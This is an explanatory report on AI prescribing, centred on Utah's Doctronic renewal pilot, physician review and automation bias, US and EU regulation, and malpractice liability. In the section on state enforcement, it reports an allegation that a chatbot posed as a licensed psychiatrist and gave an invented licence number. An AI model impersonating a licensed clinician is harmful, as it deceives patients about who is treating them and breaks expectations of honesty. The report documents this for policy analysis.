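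The final error rate depends on how many errors the flags catch. If they catch only 10 of the 50, the rate is 4.7%, hardly better than with no review. Language models are poor at detecting when they lack the facts to decide, as the headache simulations in the previous section showed, so flags based only on a model's own uncertainty estimates may not be enough.

Showing doctors other models' ratings of a recommendation may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval,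 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two additions together, so it is unclear which one helped. Doctors also reviewed every case in the trial. If a clinic sent them only the red cases, nobody would review an error that all three models had rated green.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without evidence that the human changes anything. They suggest asking what effect the human has and who has measured it. Most clinics couldn't answer these questions, because they learn of a missed error only if a patient is harmed and someone works out why.

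Airports test their screeners with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A clinic could test its doctors in a similar way by adding prescriptions it knows to be wrong to the approval queue. It would tell the doctors that it does this but not when, and it would block any of these prescriptions they approved from reaching the pharmacy. The share the doctors stop is an estimate of c. To estimate f, the clinic could ask a second doctor to judge a sample of the prescriptions that the first one changed, without telling the second doctor which version came from the AI.

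The estimates would be rough at first. A doctor who stops 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured c of 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. At one planted error a day per doctor, even this rough estimate would take ten working weeks, so a clinic would learn about its reviewers as a group well before it could judge any one of them. The planted errors might also improve the review, because bad prescriptions would no longer be so rare.

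Errors planted to test doctors' review would have to resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes. A tenfold overdose is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, but a missing kidney test is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. A clinic that planted only overdoses could get an excellent score and still know very little about how often its doctors overlook a missing kidney test.

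## What has Utah's prescription-renewal pilot shown?

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is the first in the US to let an AI decide whether to renew a patient's prescription. Doctronic's own doctors have accepted most of the AI's decisions, and neither the company nor the state has reported a serious injury. But few people have used the service. For at least the first seven months, a doctor also had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the results so far mostly reflect an AI and a doctor working together.

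Utah could allow the pilot because a 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules for a company, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

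### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose the bus driver has taken amlodipine for a year and has no refills left. She opens a free account on the website of Doctronic, which must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the agreement, her request then goes through five steps.

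1. An outside identity service confirms who she is. This also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra pills.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If they don't match, the request ends there.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If her doctor raised her dose from 5 mg to 10 mg last month, the bottle is out of date, and her case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
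4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, changes in her health and any blood tests she was due.
5. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose or escalates the case to a doctor.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

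The fourth step depends heavily on the patient. If amlodipine has made the bus driver's ankles swell, she may blame long hours of sitting and report no side effects. A doctor in the same room might notice the swelling, but one renewing the prescription from a list on a screen would not.

### Which drugs qualify

The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin C and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, the list also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

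That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests to be used safely. The memo also proposes new testing rules for drugs on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need current laboratory results on file, and those on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

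Public criticism of the drug list led to a safety change that the private review had not. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch, and the state removed several drugs on their advice, but flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, stayed on it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then raised concerns in public, and the memo proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs. By July the state had removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

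### When a doctor checks the AI

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. By Baum and Laux's test, the doctor is in the loop only in the first phase. In the second, a doctor who finds a mistake has to contact a patient who may already be taking the pills.

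Accounts differ on how many renewals doctors review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* refers to 250 cases. Fortune reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of later interactions. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic, in November, also reported 250 for each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase.

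The agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing, so the rule may have changed after the signing. The difference is large because the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If each class needs 250 reviewed renewals, doctors must check at least 2,250 before the AI can work alone in all of them. A class with few requests could stay in the first phase for years.

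It is also unclear what result would end the first phase. Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but the agreement sets no score the AI has to reach.

In July, AP reported that doctors were still reviewing all renewals and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. About seven months into the pilot, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still involved. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open on 19 November but did not say which phase it was in. The agreement's twelve months would have ended by then if they began at signing, so the state has presumably either granted the one extension allowed or counted the twelve months from the launch.

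### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| … and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| … and the first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
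| … and neither doctor accepted the renewal | 22 |
| AI escalated the case to a doctor | 280 |
| … and the doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| … and the doctor called it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor questioned about 65 of the 720 recommendations, or 9%. A second doctor reviewed only those cases, and Doctronic reports 97% agreement by counting a renewal as a success if either doctor accepted it. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the other 655 recommendations and questioned 5% of them, about 33 more renewals would have been in dispute.

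The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had an interest in the result, even if they judged carefully and honestly. They also saw a finished recommendation, which makes agreeing easier, and relied on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a new kidney problem, the reviewers probably didn't know about it either and could agree with a bad renewal. The company's earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, cited as evidence in its proposal to the state, had a similar weakness.

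The more common complaint was that the system was too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would save some patients a needless wait, but it would probably also approve some requests that a doctor should have reviewed. Suppose that, for every 1,000 requests, the new settings approve 60 of the 87 cases that didn't need a doctor and 10 of the 193 that did. Whether that is a good trade depends on which drugs those ten patients take, and it would be a bad one if they were all on blood thinners.

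### Nine months of requests

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data, which the broadcaster KUER published on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the service received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

That is far fewer renewals than the May results would suggest. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of the 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations. Doctors' objections can't explain the gap, because the first doctor would have accepted about 1,520 of those straight away. The most likely explanation is that many requests ended before the AI made a decision. Patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check, or given up when the website asked for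 a photograph. If the 72% counts only requests that reached a decision, 600 renewals would imply about 830 such requests, and nearly two-thirds of all requests would have ended earlier. The AI may also have become more cautious after May, or the two reports may define a completed request differently.

The 13 safety flags fit the earlier results better. They make up at least 2.2% of the completed renewals, if those are roughly the ones that doctors reviewed, compared with the 3% of recommendations that neither doctor accepted in the first five months. They are also compatible with the company's statement that there were no adverse events, because in the first phase a doctor can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, the doctor would see it too late to stop it. At a rate of 2–3%, 20 to 30 of the first 1,000 renewals would go out even though two doctors would have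 rejected them.

### What zero harms would prove

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the system's disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

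How reassuring is a record without harm? The sum used earlier for AMIE's 100 uninterrupted chats applies here too. If every renewal has the same chance p of seriously harming the patient, the chance of no harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest rate of harm that is reasonably compatible with observing no harm. At that rate, one pilot in twenty would have no cases of harm by chance.

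| Renewals without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harms in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But a first phase of 250 patients with no problems would be weak evidence for a service intended to treat tens of thousands.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. Doctronic has to report the bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who ends up in hospital with a bleeding ulcer may never tell the company. If a share d of harms comes to light, the formula becomes

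p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With 600 renewals and one harm in five reported, the highest plausible rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

An average over all the drugs can also hide a dangerous class of drugs. Several hundred safe renewals of allergy tablets and vitamins are almost no evidence that renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, is safe. If 50 of the renewals were for blood thinners and none caused harm, the true rate of harm for that class could still be about 6%. This is a good reason to count the 250 separately for each class of drug.

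Renewals by doctors also harm some patients, but the pilot has no comparison group to show how many. The service might also prevent harm by keeping people on drugs they would otherwise have stopped. The office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. If the service kept many such people on their drugs, it could do more good than harm even with occasional mistakes. But patients whose own doctor would have renewed the drug gain only convenience. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases.

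### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service went live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions. Without this review, they said, patients who keep renewing may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

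The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor approved every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should take such positions in public meetings. They invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

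The reply is a fair answer to the demand for an immediate halt, if the doctors' review works. But the board was also worried about later phases, and a doctor's approval in the first phase doesn't justify phases without it. In correspondence with the board, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current reviews but objected to an AI approving renewals by itself. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension.

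The board has a weaker case if it means that doctors now reassess the patient at every refill. The office's memo describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill, of up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody can say whether the AI falls short of ordinary practice, or by how much.

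The memo also explains the limits of these comparisons. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, but Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation and a record of filled prescriptions. A patient's past results also matter most in long-term illness. Since the dispute, the state and the board have formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### What the AI can't see

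Surescripts can show that the bus driver collected her tablets. It doesn't reliably show her lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies or notes from a recent hospital stay. Suppose she takes lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, instead of amlodipine, and a blood test last month pointed to kidney disease. Her clinic has the result, but she hasn't opened the letter about it. The AI asks whether she has had her blood tests, she truthfully answers yes, and the renewal goes through.

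In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues focused their criticism on the data available to the system. They found nothing in the public materials to show that it can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Escalation is the pilot's main safeguard once doctors stop approving each renewal, and gaps in the data weaken it.

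The state considered three remedies in its memo. Utah could forbid a renewal unless Doctronic obtained the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend one or the other and, if the patient declined both, record the reason. Or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option because a strict rule would exclude some of the people who need the service most. By one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

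That is a real drawback, but the memo's argument that the extra safety would be modest rests partly on a claim that isn't quite true, that the list already excludes drugs that need laboratory monitoring. A compromise would be to require records or an appointment only for drugs where a missing result could be dangerous. The memo's proposals for blood thinners and chlorthalidone partly do this. An apixaban patient would first get a 30-day supply, then see a doctor at about day 90 and have a doctor's review twice a year. Any sign of bleeding would send the request to a doctor.

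### Who answers for a renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify the doctor, and a licensing board can investigate. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that an automated renewal spreads responsibility among five parties: the company that built the AI, the pharmacy, the state, the patient who accepted the terms of service, and a contracted doctor who had reviewed only other patients' requests.

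The state's agreement with Doctronic adds to the difficulty. A renewal may name a doctor as the prescriber, but the state has agreed not to discipline that doctor merely for relying on the AI, provided the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. The state has also exempted the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision, so an investigator could probably reconstruct what happened, but the patient's next doctor might find that harder.

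Injured patients keep their legal remedies under the agreement, but Doctronic's terms could make them hard to use. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the limit would be $200. In a May memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration.

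### How patients have responded

Uptake has been low. In January, Oskowitz expected that tens of thousands of people might use the system in its first year, according to Fortune. The 2,317 requests up to September average between eight and nine a day, and some people made several.

This is poor evidence that patients reject AI renewals. Many people in Utah have probably never heard of the service, and Doctronic needs the state's approval to mention the agreement in its advertising. Others can get a renewal by phoning their own doctor. Use of the service is equally poor evidence that patients accept AI renewals, because its users are people who were willing to try it.

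Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, but he gave no figures. A patient with three long-term prescriptions who finds the first renewal easy will naturally renew the other two the same way, so quick repeat use shows that the process is convenient. It would be a better sign of acceptance if she returned 90 days later instead of going to her doctor.

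The state has reported few complaints. In the first three months, it received customer-support enquiries unrelated to safety, which it passed to Doctronic, and anecdotal praise for the service's round-the-clock availability, multiple languages and thorough questions. The share of patients who ask for a human doctor, perhaps the plan's most direct measure of acceptance, becomes a formal benchmark only in the second phase. Patient surveys are not planned until the third.

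The early plans didn't include an independent evaluation either, as the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello noted in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also warned that a patient who skips the visit loses a chance for preventive care. The state has since started a review of Doctronic's results by ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. These clinicians will be independent of the company, but if they see only the information the AI collected, they will still miss anything it failed to collect.

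### Other pilots

Utah has approved more AI pilots without waiting for the final results of this one. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the programme also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Stevens (2026) writes in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new projects cover acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

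The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues initial prescriptions. For a renewal, a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, so the AI mainly has to notice what has changed. For a first prescription, it must also diagnose the condition correctly and choose among treatments the patient has never tried. Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

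Doctronic's founders also hope to expand the system by prescribing antibiotics in low-risk cases and adding injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once they have shown that it is safe. The company has talked to regulators in Arizona, according to Fierce Healthcare. A second state could run a more informative pilot by randomly offering eligible patients either an AI renewal or a prompt renewal from a doctor, then comparing hospital visits in each group and how many patients were still taking their medicine after a year.

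## What does the law require, and who is liable?

In the United States, software that advises a doctor can often avoid federal review, while software that issues prescriptions by itself faces federal and state rules that fit together badly. The European Union regulates such advisory software more strictly, but its main rule on human oversight of AI doesn't yet apply to medical devices. If an AI-chosen treatment harms a patient, courts in both places still rely mostly on malpractice law that predates AI.

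### Devices and the practice of medicine

The FDA controls which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the US, and a device can be software. The states license doctors and define the practice of medicine. This division works well for surgery, where the FDA regulates the scalpel and the state licenses the surgeon, but an AI that writes prescriptions resembles both a device and a doctor.

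According to AP, Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. But Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the service is a device under the FDA's guidance. If he is right, Utah's waiver isn't enough, because a state can suspend only its own rules. As of April, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot.

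States can also use their power to regulate medical practice against AI companies. In May 2026 Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies because one of its chatbots had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given an invented licence number. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) explains that the state is accusing the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. No court had ruled on the claim by that summer.

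### When decision support isn't a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) provides a full transcript. To escape regulation, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from a sensor.
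2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To make such a review possible, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show which facts about the patient matter and which are missing.

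In two of the agency's examples, whether software counts as a device depends on the information it gives the doctor. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs is not a device if it gives the doctor the full reports of the underlying studies and shows which of them best match the patient. Software that ranks treatments for depression without providing either kind of information is a device.

However, the exemption depends on whether the software makes a review possible, and a doctor who approves sixty prescriptions an hour may never do one. Access to sources doesn't guarantee a good review, as the dermatology study showed.

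The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because a hurried doctor can't review the reasons for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. The same argument could apply to a doctor who has a minute to approve each prescription in a queue, but the agency's examples concern medical urgency, such as strokes, not workload.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency did not change its reading of the statute. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could go back to enforcing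 the rules.

### The bus driver's prescription under federal law

The rules treat quite similar products differently. This is how they would probably apply to software that helps choose the bus driver's blood pressure drug:

| What the software does | Probable status |
| --- | --- |
| Gives her doctor a list of suitable drugs, with the guideline and the readings it used | Not a device |
| Recommends only amlodipine to her doctor | Device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if no other drug is appropriate |
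| Analyses continuous readings from a wearable sensor and recommends a drug to her doctor | Device |
| Recommends amlodipine directly to her | Device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients |
| Sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval | Device on Bressman's reading, but the guidance doesn't mention AI prescribing |

Several drugs are appropriate for the bus driver, so software that recommends only amlodipine doesn't seem to qualify for the FDA's leniency. Yet the agency's examples of lenient treatment include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, and doctors often have a choice of antibiotics too. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. A developer can avoid the problem by ranking amlodipine first on a list of four drugs, because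 the exemption covers ranked lists. This probably wouldn't make the doctor's decision much more independent.

The rules are less clear on software that writes a finished prescription for a doctor to approve. To be exempt, software must not "replace or direct" the doctor's judgement. But the FDA says it won't enforce the rules against software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, including possible drugs, if a professional is meant to review, revise and finalise the plan. It might treat software that drafts prescriptions the same way.

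A product that counts as a device can still reach patients if the FDA authorises it. Automated insulin systems have done so for years. In June 2026 UpDoc, the company on one of the ARPA-H teams, announced FDA clearance for an AI that talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by a clinician. Manatt Health describes it as the first clearance of a product in which patients deal directly with a large language model. (In July an FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, so perhaps it doesn't class UpDoc's product as one.)

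### Bills that would let AI prescribe

Federal drug law requires a licensed practitioner to authorise a prescription. The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025 (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). In July 2026 it was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

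The bill's existence is some evidence that AI can't already prescribe under federal law, though legislators sometimes propose bills just to remove doubt. Bressman concludes only that the law is unsettled.

Some state legislators want to license AI services directly. The most detailed proposal is the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, which would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license companies that run clinical AI. A licensed service could prescribe any drug within its board-approved scope except controlled substances. Some licences would require a human provider who could intervene, while others would allow the AI to work without human supervision of each case.

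The bill's procedures favour companies that want to enter the market. Only one of the board's 11 members would have to be a physician. The board would normally have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Rules that materially restricted what licensed services could do would need a two-thirds vote, substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and a finding that no milder restriction would address the risk.

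Iowa's bill and a similar one in Idaho follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI in medicine. Neither was expected to pass after the states' 2026 sessions ended. Montana may be next, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, a page from AFT, a union that represents health workers.

Doctors and nurses have opposed these bills. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for independent physicians, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a human with health care training should serve as a safety check, especially while the models are so new. Cicero's Adam Meier told AP that such opposition comes mainly from economic fears. Both doctors and the companies seeking licences have an economic interest in who may prescribe, but that does not establish whether Tibben is right about safety.

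### Laws on human review and disclosure

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. Few of these laws concern the choice of a drug. Several require human review before an insurer refuses to pay for care. Colorado and Maine require therapists to review any treatment plan that AI generates. So a patient may have a clearer right to human judgement when an AI denies coverage for a drug than when it selects the drug.

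Disclosure laws also vary by state. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. Texas more broadly requires disclosure when AI is part of a health care service or treatment, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Update*. In the Pew survey described earlier, more people wanted to know about AI that makes a diagnosis than about AI that takes notes.

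California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on messages about a patient's care written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The law treats that review as a substitute for telling the patient. This makes sense if disclosure is meant to warn patients about unchecked mistakes, but not if they have a right to know how their care was chosen. Since January 2026, California has also prohibited AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence, as Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains.

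Iowa's bill would require more disclosure than most of these laws. Patients would learn that an AI had generated and carried out the decision, and that they could ask for a human review, which "may incur additional costs or time". The possible cost might make that right less useful to patients with little money.

### Rules in the European Union

EU law has no close equivalent of the American exemption. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside body's assessment before companies can sell it. AI that needs such an assessment counts as high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

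Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU AI Act does not require a doctor to approve every AI-chosen treatment. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so in some cases it could be enough for a clinician to monitor the system and step in when needed. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for AI-chosen drugs.

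These duties do not yet bind the makers of medical devices. The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An AI that prescribed a blood pressure drug by itself would probably fall under this rule. Because the AI would use health data, the provider would generally need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and would also need safeguards for the patient.

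A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a doctor clicks to approve it. European regulators have advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. By analogy, an AI's recommendation could be an automated decision if doctors approved nearly everything it proposed. The case concerned loans, so it is uncertain how courts would apply it to prescriptions.

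### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the software recommends lisinopril to the bus driver, her doctor approves it, and it harms her because neither took account of a recent kidney test. To win a malpractice case in the US or Germany, she would generally have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her injury. The breach is usually the hardest part to prove. The court asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances, and the software's recommendation doesn't settle that question.

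She might also have a claim against the clinic, which can be liable for its employees' negligence and perhaps for choosing or maintaining the software badly. She could sue the developer too, but it might argue that the doctor's decision to approve the drug broke the chain of causation. A California bill, AB 2575, would prevent developers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke that chain. States introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI in 2026, but none had passed when Manatt Health reviewed them in the summer.

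In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product under the directive, so a patient can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that the developer was careless. The patient still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume either of these in some technically complex cases.

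If no doctor approves a prescription, there may be no individual doctor to sue. The patient then depends on the company's legal duties, finances and terms of service. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the model for the state licensing bills, would require AI providers to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance. This insurance would help even patients who never sue, because an insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to examine the system before covering it.

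### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen suggested that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Experiments so far have not supported this.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, but no US physicians, in 2023 and 2024. They chose these groups because lay juries usually decide whether an American doctor was negligent, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

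Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given and the AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
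| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

The American averages fit a simple sum:

rating = 4.74 + 0.42 × A + 0.29 × S

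For a doctor facing an American jury, giving the dose the AI recommended may help about as much as giving the standard dose. When the AI recommends a non-standard dose, these two effects roughly cancel out, so the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice are close.

German adults gave somewhat more weight to standard care. Among the German physicians, the AI's support improved ratings by about half a point on average, while choosing the standard dose made no clear difference. These physicians work at university hospitals and may be more open to new treatments than the experts a court would appoint.

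The article's title suggests that following AI advice can protect a doctor, but no participant judged a doctor who hadn't used AI, so the gap could just as well come from a penalty for rejecting the advice. The average rating was also above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so even the least popular decision seemed fairly reasonable to most people. Participants rated a short scenario on their own, which is very different from reaching a verdict after days of testimony and argument.

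The American result has held up since 2021, when Kevin Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with the same story, before ChatGPT was released. A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar result for diagnosis. Mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed than if both had missed it.

### Deference or independent judgement

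These results suggest that liability encourages doctors to defer when an AI recommends standard care. But a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to do harm:

risk = h × L

A doctor's legal risk is the chance that the patient is harmed multiplied by the chance that a court then holds her liable. Suppose the chance of liability after harm is 20% if she followed the AI's advice and 35% if she rejected it. If following the advice would harm 10 in 100 patients, her legal risk is 2%. If she has good reason to think her own plan would harm only 8 in 100, that plan is better for patients but raises her legal risk to 2.8%. Rejecting the advice lowers her legal risk only if it brings the harm below about 5.7 in 100. These numbers are illustrative because the experiments measured opinions, not verdicts.

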